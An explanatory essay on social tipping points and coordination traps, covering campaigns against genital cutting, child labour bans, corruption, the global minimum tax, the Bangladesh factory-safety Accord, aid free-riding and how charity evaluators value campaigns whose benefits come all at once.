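The circle had no effect on average. *Changing Harmful Norms* (La Ferrara, 2025) compares meetings by how much support people had expected beforehand. Where they had expected a lot, 2.1 per cent of daughters underwent infibulation after a public declaration, against 4.9 per cent without any intervention. Where they had expected little, the figures were 5.4 and 3.8 per cent. These numbers are small, so the apparent harm may be chance. But a nearly empty circle could plausibly convince people that the custom is secure. If so, a campaign should find out how many people will step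 forward before asking them to do it in public.

Information does not always work this well. *Does it matter what others think?* (Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which some Ethiopian parents heard how many people in a nearby community opposed cutting. Fathers who heard this became 8 percentage points less likely to say they planned to cut a daughter, but mothers' stated plans did not change, and the result for fathers weakened after a correction for testing several outcomes. The message was a short script about another village, which may be why it did less than a vote among neighbours.

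Campaigns can also change what families want for their daughters. Lucia Corno and Eliana La Ferrara studied two approaches in Sierra Leone, where genital cutting is part of a girl's initiation into a women's society. One used group discussions of the harm, and the other encouraged communities to keep the ceremony but replace the cutting with another sign of initiation. Three years later, each had reduced the chance that a girl was cut by 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 23 per cent, without needing a whole village to switch at once.

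### Can a milder custom lead to none?

In Somalia, a less severe form of cutting called Sunna largely replaced infibulation during the 1990s. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with three choices to show that whether this change brings the country closer to ending cutting depends on the social penalties at each step.

Suppose that, apart from what others think, a family values the severe form of cutting at 0, the mild form at 60 and no cutting at 100. Where everyone practises the severe form, neighbours impose a penalty of 50 for the mild form and 120 for no cutting. The mild form is then worth 10 and no cutting −20, so families switch to the mild form, though they would not have gone straight to no cutting. Once everyone practises the mild form, suppose the penalty for no cutting falls to 30. No cutting is then worth 70, more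 than the mild form's 60, and the practice ends. If the penalty falls only to 50, no cutting is worth 50 and families keep the mild form.

The Somali data suggest that Sunna has become such a norm. But when the researchers simulated a policy that moved 10 per cent of people from Sunna to no cutting, the rest followed. A threshold of at most 10 per cent would be encouraging, but the model was fitted to data in which very few families had stopped cutting.

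Working from home might similarly lead to other paid work for women where custom keeps them indoors. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott cite a study in which three times as many women accepted jobs they could do at home as accepted office jobs. Nobody yet knows whether home-based work eventually makes office work more acceptable, but the women earn money in the meantime.

### Tipping in the laboratory

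A threshold is easier to see in an experiment than in a village. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, random pairs of participants earned money if they chose the same name for a pictured face. After each group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began insisting on a different one. Most of the other participants switched if these people made up at least about 25 per cent of the group; otherwise the old name survived.

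*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, reports a large laboratory experiment on a norm that became harmful as people's preferences gradually changed. Each participant had to weigh the benefit of leaving the norm against the cost of acting differently from others. In 96 per cent of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept it after it had become bad for them, but helping them understand the benefits of change led most to drop it.

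These results show that thresholds can exist and that theory can predict them when researchers know the payoffs, but they do not establish that the 25 per cent threshold applies to villages. In the marriage example, the threshold was 30 or 10 per cent depending on how harmful families thought cutting was. The names in Centola's game were equally good, a mismatch cost a few cents, and the minority never gave up because the researchers had told it not to. Parents who stop cutting risk their daughter's future. Villagers also deal mainly with relatives and neighbours, and Krueger and colleagues point out that the structure of a network can make an expected threshold disappear.

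### Child labour

Child labour has the clearest connection to poverty. In *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998), Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van assume that parents send their children to work only when adults earn too little, and that employers can use children in place of adults. When many children work, adult wages fall, so parents need their children to work.

Suppose a district has 100 families, each with one adult worker and children who can together do half an adult's work. Parents keep their children at home if the adult earns at least 40 a day. The daily adult wage is 100 minus half the labour supply, measured in adult workers. If only adults work, the wage is 50, and no family needs its children to earn. If all the children work too, the labour supply rises to 150, the adult wage falls to 25, and each family earns 37.5 in total. Both situations are equilibria. A ban on child labour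 would move the district from the second to the first, and the government could then repeal the ban without children returning to work.

The result depends on how strongly wages respond. If employers instead pay 45 minus a tenth of the labour on offer, the adult wage is 35 without child labour and 30 with it. A ban would cut a family's income from 45 to 35, and parents would send their children back to work as soon as the ban ended.

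India's Child Labour Act of 1986 barred children under 14 from certain occupations and industries. Prashant Bharadwaj, Leah Lakdawala and Nicholas Li (2020), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, used surveys from before and after the law to compare children below the age limit with older ones. Children's wages fell, more children worked, fewer went to school, and families consumed less.

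A ban was assumed to take children out of the labour market, but India's law left out most farm work and work in family businesses, and employers elsewhere could often ignore it. Employers who still hired children risked a fine and paid them less to make up for it. If a family needs 30 a week from its children, they have to work a total of four days at 7.50 a day instead of three at 10. The Indian result is therefore strong evidence against weakly enforced bans where families are poor, but it does not show whether a complete ban would have led to a better equilibrium.

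Raising adult incomes avoids this problem. In the first district, a grant of 16 a day to each family would bring adult income to 41. Parents would withdraw their children, wages would rise to 50, and the grant could end. Eric Edmonds and Nina Pavcnik (2005) found support for the underlying assumption in Vietnam, where higher rice prices accounted for almost half of the fall in rural child labour in the 1990s. Their finding does not show that there were two equilibria. But a grant helps poor families even if there is only one, whereas a ban may hurt them.

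### Corruption and the claims of relatives

Most anti-corruption programmes try to help honest superiors monitor dishonest officials. *Why Anticorruption Reforms Fail* (Persson, Rothstein and Teorell, 2013) draws on interviews in Kenya and Uganda to argue that this fails where corruption is the norm, because the people who should punish it also profit from it. Even those who condemn bribery see little point in being the only honest person. The paper therefore describes corruption as a collective-action problem.

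Corruption has a tipping point only if honest people make it riskier. Suppose a bribe is worth 20 to an official, being reported costs him 100, and one colleague, chosen at random, sees each bribe. If honest colleagues always report, taking bribes pays only while fewer than 20 per cent of colleagues are honest. A temporary campaign that raised the honest share above 20 per cent could have a lasting effect. But if the boss takes a cut and ignores reports, bribery pays however many officials are honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reform needs permanent enforcement from outside the office.

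Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer (2022), in *The Curse of Good Intentions*, gave residents of Lagos anti-corruption messages and then let them play a game in which they could pay a bribe. The messages mostly failed to discourage bribery, and some encouraged it, especially among people who already thought corruption was pervasive. This supports the claim that people copy what they think others do, and suggests that campaigns stressing how widespread a problem is can backfire.

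In 2004, Georgia dismissed its entire traffic police and hired a smaller, better-paid force. Roadside bribery fell sharply. Replacing everyone at once may have moved the police past a threshold, but better pay and closer supervision could have produced the same result even if no threshold existed.

The duty to share income with relatives can also lower people's earnings. In Kenya, Pamela Jakiela and Owen Ozier (2016) found that women in an experiment gave up some expected earnings to hide how much money they had. The women behaved as if relatives and neighbours would claim 4 per cent of any visible income. Eliana Carranza and colleagues (2022), in *The Social Tax*, offered factory workers in Côte d'Ivoire savings accounts for any increase in their earnings. When the account was private, 60 per cent of workers accepted it, against 14 per cent when their relatives and friends would know about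 it. Offering a private account raised attendance by 10 per cent and earnings by 11 per cent.

Each worker gained from the account without others having to change, so this is not a coordination trap, and a bank can help without changing the custom. Workers also gave no less to others than before, which matters because relatives who share are often a poor family's only insurance against illness.

### Looking for a threshold before paying for a campaign

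A charity can look for a threshold by asking families privately whether they would give up a practice if 20, 40 or 60 of every 100 neighbours had. Suppose it gets these answers in two villages:

| If this many of 100 families had stopped | Would stop in the first village | Would stop in the second village |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 |
| 40 | 50 | 36 |
| 60 | 80 | 44 |
| 80 | 95 | 52 |

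If 20 families in the first village stop, only 10 are willing to continue without the custom, so it returns. If 40 stop, 50 are willing, and the number keeps rising. The threshold is about 30, so a campaign that recruits 35 families could end the practice almost completely. In the second village, the number of families that have stopped moves towards about 33 from any starting point, so a temporary campaign would waste money. The charity would do better to change what families believe about the harm or what they lose by stopping.

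People may not do what they say, so the charity should test their answers on a small scale. It could recruit 10, 25 or 40 families in each village, choosing the number at random, and then look for a lasting jump among the families it did not recruit, as in the proposed trials of cash transfers.

The charity should also check that people are more likely to take part when they learn that many others will. Before a protest in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told randomly chosen people how many others planned to attend. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to go, perhaps because they thought they weren't needed. An anti-bribery campaign that relies on volunteers to report bribes could have the same problem. It is less likely to arise with marriage norms, because a family looking for a husband for its daughter has a direct interest in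 how many other families have stopped following the norm.

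## Can competing governments agree to stop undercutting one another?

Many governments compete for the same investors, and one that raises its taxes or safety standards alone loses business to the rest. Even if they all agree to keep their taxes up, each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, which makes this a multipolar trap in the strict sense. Such an agreement is harder to keep than one among families to give up a harmful custom, because families that give it up together have no reason to go back to it.

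### Two countries and one factory

Suppose a company wants to build a factory that will earn a profit of 100 a year, and two poor countries compete for it. Each can tax the profit at 30 or 20 per cent. The company chooses the lower rate, or tosses a coin if the rates are the same. The table gives the yearly revenue each country can expect, with Country A's listed first.

| | B taxes at 30% | B taxes at 20% |
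|---|---|---|
| A taxes at 30% | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
| A taxes at 20% | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

Country A expects more revenue at the lower rate whatever Country B does. It expects 20 instead of 15 if Country B keeps the higher rate, and 10 instead of nothing if Country B chooses the lower one. The same is true of Country B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with 10 instead of 15. Either country could then cut its rate further, to 15 per cent, and expect 15 instead of 10. According to International Tax Review's *The IMF's new paper on spillovers*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also treats tax competition as a prisoner's dilemma.

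The answer changes if the company gains more from a road than from a lower tax. Suppose a country that taxes at 30 per cent also builds a road, which costs it 10 a year and raises the factory's profit to 140. The company would keep 98 there after tax, compared with 80 in a country with a 20 per cent rate and no road.

| | B: 30% and a road | B: 20% and no road |
|---|---|---|
| A: 30% and a road | 11, 11 | 32, 0 |
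| A: 20% and no road | 0, 32 | 10, 10 |

Now each country does better with the higher tax and the road, whatever the other does. Only one road will serve the factory, but farmers can use both. This works only if the road raises the factory's profit by more than about 14 per cent. Otherwise the company prefers the lower tax.

### How strongly countries respond

Investors respond to tax rates. *Base erosion, profit-shifting and developing countries* (Crivelli, De Mooij and Keen, 2015) cites a review which found that cutting a country's tax rate by 10 percentage points raises its stock of foreign investment by more than 30 per cent in the long run. Almost all such evidence comes from rich countries.

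Governments also respond to one another's tax cuts. Michael Devereux and colleagues found that when other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, cut their corporate tax rates by 10 points, a member cuts its own by 7 on average. In sub-Saharan Africa and the Caribbean the response is smaller, apparently 2.5 to 3 points. Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, pooled 604 estimates from 33 studies and concluded that countries do compete, although the measured size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

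Countries only partly match one another's tax cuts, so each round of cuts is smaller than the last, and competition reduces revenue without driving rates to zero. Suppose every country has its own reason to cut its rate by 1 point, and each then responds to the others' cuts. Rates eventually fall by about 3.3 points if countries respond as strongly as OECD members do, and by about 1.4 points if they respond as African and Caribbean countries do.

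A pact between two small countries might not help much. In Crivelli and colleagues' model, investment comes from a worldwide pool, and when one country raises its tax, capital moves to the others in proportion to their size. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's people raises its tax alone, it loses 0.99 units of capital per worker for each unit of tax. If a neighbour of the same size does the same, the loss shrinks only to 0.98. The two-country game fits a company that wants to serve one region, but for a company that could build anywhere, the pact would need many more members.

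Companies can also move profits without moving a factory. A subsidiary in a poor country might pay another subsidiary in a tax haven a high fee to use a trademark, so that the profit appears in the haven. In the model, the haven's size makes no difference, so a small island can draw profits from a large economy. Better roads do not prevent profit shifting either. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, summarises Crivelli and colleagues as finding that profit shifting matters most outside the OECD, while movements of real investment matter most within it.

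The long-run loss came to about 2 per cent of GDP in developing countries and 0.6 per cent in developed ones, according to RegFollower. Many low-income governments collect less than 15 per cent of GDP in tax, so a loss of 2 per cent of GDP would be more than an eighth of their revenue. Crivelli and colleagues, who made the estimate, call it very speculative, partly because havens attract companies with special arrangements that do not appear in their headline tax rates. Alex Cobham and Petr Janský later repeated the work with better revenue data and put the worldwide loss at about $500 billion a year instead of $650 billion, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Base Erosion, Profit Shifting and Developing Countries*. Most of the reduction was in OECD countries, so the gap in estimated losses between rich and poor countries widened.

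### A 15 per cent floor

In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a country taxes a subsidiary's profit of €100 at 5 per cent, it collects €10 less than the minimum. The country can collect that €10 itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters may collect it, and if that country does not, the other countries where the group operates may do so.

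A rate below 15 per cent therefore no longer attracts the company, which pays 15 per cent either way, and only gives revenue to another government. In the first example, both countries could settle at 15 per cent and expect 7.5 each. That is half of what they would collect if both kept to 30 per cent, but better than continuing the race. Low-tax countries also have a reason to join. Saudi Arabia will introduce a domestic top-up tax in January 2027, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia announces new tax to begin on January 1, 2027* (2026).

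The United States objected to foreign governments taxing American companies' profits in third countries, and threatened to retaliate. In January 2026 the 147 countries and territories that negotiate the rules agreed to a compromise. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains that American groups are now exempt from both rules that let other governments collect the missing tax. When the package appeared, the United States was the only country whose companies qualified, according to the accountancy firm MHA's *Pillar Two*. The governments plan to finish a review of the package's effects on competition by 2029.

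Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents this as protecting developing countries' first right to tax income earned on their territory. But the exemption brings back part of the dilemma, because if one poor country adopts a top-up tax and its neighbour does not, an American company can pay less in the neighbouring country, subject only to the United States' minimum tax on foreign profits.

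So far the largest known gains have gone to places where companies book a lot of profit. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Next year's sum is roughly €900 per resident. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls.

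Comparable figures for low-income countries are scarce, but the sums are probably small, because few very large groups earn much profit there and a country has to pass a top-up tax and then collect it. Even Indonesia, a middle-income country with a large tax office, has had trouble. Only a quarter of the 22,662 taxpayers it identified as apparently covered by the rules had complied, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026).

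The rules also exempt part of the profit of businesses with real staff and buildings. The exemption will eventually equal 5 per cent of their payroll plus 5 per cent of their physical assets. A factory with a profit of 100, a payroll of 400 and assets of 600 would have 50 exempt. In a country with no company tax, it would owe 15 per cent of the other 50, or 7.5. A subsidiary with the same profit that owns a trademark and employs nobody would owe the full 15. Countries can therefore still undercut one another for factories, but much less for paper profits.

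Speck also asks whether countries will now compete through incentives instead of tax rates. Suppose a government wants to give 8 to a company with a profit of 100. If it cuts the company's tax from 15 to 7, another government may collect the missing 8. If it instead collects 15 and pays the company a grant of 8, the rules count the grant as income. The company then owes 15 per cent of 108, or 16.2, so another government may collect only the missing 1.2. Rich countries can afford such grants far more easily than poor ones.

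### Safer garment factories

Governments can also attract business by tolerating dangerous factories. The economists Nancy Chau and Ravi Kanbur modelled a few large poor countries that export to rich ones alongside many small exporters. They found that a race to the bottom is possible but not inevitable. Whether one happens depends partly on how big the large exporters are compared with one another and with the small ones.

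Suppose two large exporting countries make 80 of every 100 shirts, and both require safer factories, which adds 5 cents to the cost of a shirt. If the small exporters are already working at full capacity, buyers have to pay the 5 cents. If the small exporters can easily expand, buyers will switch to them, and the two large countries will lose orders even though they cooperated with each other.

Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati compared workers' rights in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. Countries tended to weaken these rights when others did, more by neglecting enforcement than by changing the law, and mainly where standards were already low. This is what a race to the bottom would produce, though pressures common to many poor countries could explain some of it.

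On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to make them, and unions could take a brand to arbitration. A group of mostly North American companies set up a looser scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Nearly 250 brands and retailers joined one or the other, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which judged that safety had improved overall within five years.

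An agreement among buyers can make factories safer when factory owners cannot act alone. Suppose a factory sells a shirt for $3, making a profit of 10 cents, and the shop charges $15. Repairs that cost 5 cents a shirt would take half of the factory's profit but raise the shop's price by only a third of 1 per cent. If all the main buyers insist on the repairs, no factory loses orders to a cheaper and more dangerous one nearby.

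But the buyers did not promise to pay more. In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) found that the prices they paid Bangladeshi factories fell by 13 per cent after Rana Plaza. On a $3 shirt, that would be 39 cents, several times the cost of the repairs in the example. The Accord stopped brands from competing on building safety, but they kept competing on price.

Workers lost out in some ways. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2019) compared garment workers with workers in similar industries in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, using surveys from 2003 to 2016. Sick leave and some safety measures improved, but fewer workers had written contracts, and a few years after the disaster women's hourly wages had fallen significantly. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that Bangladesh had 33 per cent fewer garment factories in 2016, and 28 per cent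 fewer garment jobs in 2017, than it would have had without the disaster and the activism that followed.

These estimates do not isolate the Accord's effect, because the government also raised the minimum wage sharply in 2013. The job estimates also depend on how well a mixture of other countries represents what would otherwise have happened in Bangladesh. But the estimated losses are large enough to take seriously, and the benefit of preventing fires and collapses is hard to measure. Brands and unions have since renewed the Accord and extended it to Pakistan, which makes it harder for buyers to escape the rules by moving their orders there. In *Ten Years After Rana Plaza*, Sultan and Antar (2023) still listed decent wages and a stronger voice for workers among the remaining tasks.

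### Aid that somebody else could pay for

Rich countries face a similar temptation with aid. Suppose there are ten donors, and each dollar that any of them gives is worth 30 cents to every donor, because poverty falls, trade grows and fewer epidemics spread. A donor that gives a dollar gets back only 30 cents, so it gains by leaving the giving to others. But if all ten give a dollar, each gets $3 in benefits.

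Davies and Klasen (2013), in *Of Donor Coordination, Free-Riding, Darlings, and Orphans*, studied aid from 1988 to 2007 and found that when other donors gave a country 1 per cent more, a donor raised its own aid to that country by about 0.3 per cent. If donors were leaving the giving to others, they would have given less when others gave more and partly filled the gap when somebody cut back. Donors seem to share interests and follow the largest among them, and this matters more than the temptation to let others pay.

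The United States has provided about 54 per cent of the world's family-planning aid since 1990, and Republican presidents since Ronald Reagan have barred foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion from receiving it. Some European governments publicly called for others to fill the resulting gap. Ferrière's *Filling the “decency gap”?* found that on average the other donors neither replaced the American money nor followed the American cuts.

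The cuts of 2025 were a much larger test. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent after inflation, to $174.3 billion, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The fall of about $52 billion was the largest in any year on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three quarters of the fall, but 26 of the 34 donors gave less. Twelve donors outside the group, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, together gave about $0.6 billion more, or roughly one cent for each dollar lost. China does not report to the OECD in this way, but IMF analysts quoted in African Business' *Brutal aid cuts force a rethink* (2026) concluded that China and the Gulf states cannot make up the difference.

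In June the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecast that aid would fall a further 6.9 per cent this year, to its lowest level since 2014. Sixteen donors plan cuts totalling $12 billion, and seventeen others plan increases totalling $0.7 billion. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa will probably fall by 11.6 per cent, after falling 26.3 per cent last year. Aid for malaria control could be up to 59.6 per cent lower in 2026 than in 2024, if each donor divides its budget much as it did before. Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026), in *Aid is shrinking*, still used the 23 and 6.9 per cent figures in late November.

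Nobody filled the gap, but that does not prove donors were waiting for one another to pay. Britain, for example, is reducing its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for defence. The reason for the gap matters less to a private donor than the gap itself. Charity can displace government spending, but a gift for bed nets probably displaces less of it when governments are withdrawing anyway.

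### What makes an agreement hold

| Agreement | Who checks | What happens to those who stay out or cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax | Tax authorities | Another government can collect the tax, except from American groups |
| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | Factories lose the members' orders, and unions can take brands to arbitration |
| Aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income | The OECD, which publishes each donor's figure | Nothing |

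Only four of the 34 donors reached the aid target in 2025, although the target is decades old and everyone can see who misses it. Monitoring without a penalty has not been enough to get most donors to meet it.

Agreements are easier to keep with few members, because each can watch the others. Steinwand (2015), in *Aid Fragmentation and Lead Donorship*, argues that donors coordinate better where one of them has a long and exclusive relationship with the recipient, and finds that such relationships are in long-term decline. But an agreement can be large if governments gain nothing by staying out. In Alexander's story of the fish farms, Mike gains by refusing to use a filter. The minimum tax works as if the other farms could bill him for refusing.

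The American exemption shows that such penalties work only if the other members are willing to impose them, and they were not willing to penalise the largest economy. Bangladeshi factories were easier to penalise because they depended on the brands' orders.

Donors are also slower to cut funding they have promised over several years. In 2025 they cut core funding for the United Nations by 27 per cent, while their payments to the World Bank rose by 6.4 per cent because they had promised the money in earlier funding rounds. That protection is temporary, since the OECD expects payments to the World Bank to fall by 6.3 per cent this year.

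### Low costs as a poor country's advantage

Some economists object to any such floor. They argue that a poor country has worse roads, fewer trained workers and slower ports than a rich one, so it has to offer investors something else, and low taxes and wages may be all it has. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, makes this case in *Bangladesh’s garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, citing a study by Ryo Makioka in which Indonesian firms targeted by campaigners cut employment by 30 per cent.

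The objection is strongest when the floor also applies to competition between poor countries and rich ones. Suppose a factory would earn 120 in a rich country that taxes profit at 25 per cent, and 100 in a poor country that taxes it at 5 per cent. The company would keep 90 in the rich country and 95 in the poor one, so it would build in the poor one. With a strict floor of 15 per cent, it would keep only 85 there and would choose the rich country instead. A rule meant to help poor governments would then drive the factory away. The exemption for payroll and buildings largely solves this. If half the factory's profit is exempt and the poor country doesn't tax that half, the company keeps 92.5 and still builds there.

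If workers in one country produce half as much per hour as workers in another, employers will hire them only at lower pay, so a common minimum wage would put many of them out of work. An agreement among countries with similar productivity would do much less damage, since they mostly compete with one another. But its members would still lose orders to any exporter that stayed out and could expand production.

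When a shirt company shifts profits by paying a trademark fee to an affiliate in a tax haven, the country where the shirts are made gains no jobs and loses tax revenue. A rule against shifting profits would therefore protect a poor country's revenue without weakening its competitive advantage.

Unsafe buildings are a harder case, because some workers might reasonably accept a little more risk for a job that pays better than farm labour. That argument holds only if they know the risk and are free to refuse it. At Rana Plaza, cracks appeared in the building the day before it fell, and managers ordered people back to work.

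## Can cost-effectiveness estimates value change that comes all at once?

A donor can pay for malaria medicine, whose effects researchers have measured many times, or for a campaign to change a custom or a law, which may achieve nothing for years and then suddenly succeed. To choose between them, the donor needs to estimate how much good the next donation would do in each case. Charity evaluators have a well-developed method for the medicine, but two philosophers argue that it misleads donors about the campaign.

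### The next dollar

In African regions where malaria is seasonal, young children can take a preventive medicine during the four months when infections peak. A full course costs about $7 per child, and GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life this way at about $4,000. On these figures, it takes roughly 570 courses to prevent one death, because most of the children would have survived without the medicine.

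GiveWell starts with the effect measured in trials and adjusts it for local conditions, such as how many children die of malaria. It also tries to account for money that a government or another donor would otherwise have spent. GiveWell (2017) acknowledges that some of these adjustments are informed guesses, including the one for how well a programme will work outside the original trials.

The effect of the next gift, which economists call the marginal effect, can differ from the average effect. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a charity that could spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each. Another $2 million would pay for nets in areas with less malaria and save 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but anyone who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life.

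GiveWell therefore makes separate estimates for each country or region. In March 2024 it estimated that saving a life with malaria medicine cost about $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo. The $4,000 figure is an average over grants from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell uses it as a rough guide to future grants and expects costs to rise gradually as the best opportunities run out.

### When past results mislead

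Côté and Steuwer use the term "myopic marginalism" for dividing a programme's past benefits by its costs, or the latest increase in benefits by the latest increase in costs, and assuming that the next dollar will do about as well. GiveWell is more careful, since it looks at where the next dollar will go, but it too expects returns to change gradually. That assumption is reasonable for nets and medicine but fails when benefits come all at once. Côté and Steuwer imagine a farmer with a rock in her field that takes two people to lift. One worker alone can't move it, and if the farmer concludes that the next worker will also achieve nothing, she will never hire enough people to lift it.

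Suppose a campaign could end a harmful custom in a district of 1,000 families. Ending it would produce 1,000 units of benefit, but at least 400 families must join the campaign first, and each donation pays for one family. When 100 families have joined, the campaign has achieved nothing, so an evaluator who projects past results forward would value the next donation at zero. The evaluator would also value it at zero when 399 families have joined, although that donation would produce all 1,000 units. At 400 families, the average benefit is 2.5 units per family and the campaign looks like a good investment, but the next donation adds nothing because the custom is already ending.

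Donors rarely know how many families other people will pay for. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, there is one chance in 1,000 that it is exactly 399, and one more donation is worth 1 unit on average. Other beliefs give very different values:

| Families the donor expects others to fund | Chance that one more is decisive | Expected value of one more donation |
|---|---|---|
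| Exactly 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Anything from 350 to 449 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Exactly 399 | Certain | 1,000 |
| 400 or more | 0 | 0 |

If the same donation would do 2 units of good when spent on malaria medicine, the donor should choose the medicine in the second row and the campaign in the third. Only the donor's beliefs about other donors differ between the two rows. Evaluators sometimes pay to improve such beliefs. For example, GiveWell (2025) commissioned forecasts of future global health spending because cuts by others would affect where its own money is most useful.

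A funder that can pay for all 400 families does not have to guess what others will do. If it knows the threshold, it should back the campaign, which yields 2.5 units per donation compared with 2 for the medicine. The problem is therefore worst for small donors and for large funders that judge a campaign one donation at a time.

Past results are also useful when a charity repeats the same campaign in many places. Suppose it has paid for 400 families in each of 50 such districts and ended the custom in 30 of them. Its 20,000 donations have produced 30,000 units, or 1.5 per donation, which is a reasonable estimate for the next district. The objection is strongest for changes that happen only once, such as a new national law.

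### Dividing the credit

In game theory, the Shapley value is a way of dividing credit for a joint achievement. If the participants join one at a time, each adds some amount to the result. A participant's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. When two people lift a rock that neither could lift alone, the second to join adds the whole lift and the first adds nothing. Each joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

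Suppose 1,000 donors each pay for a family in the district. Only the 400th donor to arrive adds anything, and each donor has one chance in 1,000 of being that person, so each donor's Shapley value is 1 unit. This matches the expected value in the table's second row, because a donor who arrives at a random point is equally likely to have any number of others ahead, from 0 to 999. With exactly 400 donors, the value is 2.5 units each, and with 399 it is zero.

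Donors can use the calculation to decide how large a group to form. Any group of 400 to 499 does more good with the campaign than with the medicine, and a group of 500 does equally well with either. But the calculation does not show what one more donation would change. If 401 donors take part, each gets credit for about 2.49 units, although the custom would have ended even if any one of them had not donated.

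Côté and Steuwer think donors usually lack the information to calculate Shapley values, because they would need to know what groups of every size could achieve. The farmer knows that moving her rock takes two people, but a donor to a campaign against a custom may know only that the threshold, if there is one, lies somewhere between one family and all of them. Past campaigns are little help in estimating it. China was the only country that practised footbinding, so reformers there could not have learned the threshold from another country. Thresholds may also vary with local religious belief, and people can disagree about which past campaigns are similar enough to learn from.

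They contrast this with a water treatment plant, which is useless until it is finished. Engineers know roughly what it will cost to build, and once it is running it cleans about the same amount of water each day. An evaluator can therefore still estimate its cost-effectiveness.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but rough probabilities may be enough for a decision. Suppose 500 donors think there is a 60 per cent chance that 500 families would be enough to end the custom. The campaign's expected value is then 600 units, against 1,000 for the medicine, so they should buy medicine. If ending the custom were worth 5,000 units, even a 25 per cent chance would make the campaign better. Côté and Steuwer themselves say that unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others. A private survey of families could narrow the range of probabilities.

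### Is it safer to give where the evidence is strong?

Côté and Steuwer consider two defences of the evaluators. One is that recommended charities have shown that they work, while campaigns have not. Many well-meant programmes achieve nothing, and the paper cites American research in which up to 75 per cent of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit. Côté and Steuwer reply that a test supports a comparison only if it would detect success in both cases. Before the threshold, neither a promising campaign nor a hopeless one has any results, so the lack of results is weak evidence about the prospects of either.

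This reply is right about unfinished campaigns, but it does not make them more likely to succeed. If most plausible programmes fail when researchers test them, a donor should assume that most untested campaigns would fail too, and should look for a reason to think a particular one is different.

The other defence is that it is reasonable to avoid options whose chances nobody knows. Many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball choose an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, although they have no reason to think the second contains fewer red balls. GiveWell has expressed a similar preference for "strong evidence that donations can do a lot of good" over weak evidence that they can do far more.

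Côté and Steuwer accept that donors may reason this way, but deny that they must. If the preference is optional, an evaluator cannot say that donors who lack it are making a mistake. Côté and Steuwer add that the preference fits poorly with the movement's utilitarian roots, because the economist John Harsanyi's well-known argument for utilitarianism assumes that rational people do not have it.

The urns also offer the same prize, whereas nets mainly improve health and a campaign against child marriage protects girls' freedom too. If all donors make the safe choice every time, they will never fund work for freedom and justice. This argument is strong for donors who value freedom separately from health and income, but it gives others no reason to change their minds.

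Côté and Steuwer share Lechterman's worry that direct aid can displace government spending. Campaigns against child marriage are less likely to do so, so a donor who mainly wants to avoid harm may prefer them. But in Côté and Steuwer's example, a campaign that doesn't reach the threshold leaves families worse off.

They conclude that donors may reasonably support either kind of charity. They still advise against giving to rich universities, which offer neither proven direct aid nor a chance of systemic change. Among campaigns, they favour those run by open, well-managed organisations that usually meet their goals, and those that publicise how many people want change or compensate the first people to act.

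Center for Global Development's *Is It Time to Take the "You" Out of Utilitarianism?* similarly argues that when many contributions are all necessary, nobody can divide the result into exact shares. Its example is PEPFAR, the American programme that buys HIV drugs for poorer countries. PEPFAR is probably not the cheapest way to save lives, but it has saved a huge number at low cost, and the alternative was probably no programme at all. This is a good argument for supporting PEPFAR politically, but a donor with $500 still has to choose where to send it.

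### Two donors who fail together

Even donors who know exactly what each option would achieve can fail to do the most good. Suppose Alice and Bob both want to do as much good as possible. Each chooses option A or option B, and the table shows how much good they do together.

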